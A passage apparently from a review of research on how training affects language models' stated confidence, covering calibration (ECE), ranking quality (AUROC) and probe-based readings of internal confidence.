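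Training can also make the ranking worse. For text models, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that three reinforcement learning methods cut the ECE from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but the AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models kept writing the same few high scores, so they had little chance to learn that other scores would earn a better reward. An extra round of training beforehand made the models try about twice as many different scores per question and kept the AUROC higher without changing accuracy.

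Other work on text is more encouraging. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training made a model uncertain about its wrong answers, where it had been confident before, and nearly eliminated highly overconfident errors, even on its hardest question set. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 after training. That comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the untrained models wrote their confidence as text, while a probe read the trained models' confidence from their internal vectors. The probe's success suggests that a model can hold much better information about its own accuracy than its written number conveys.
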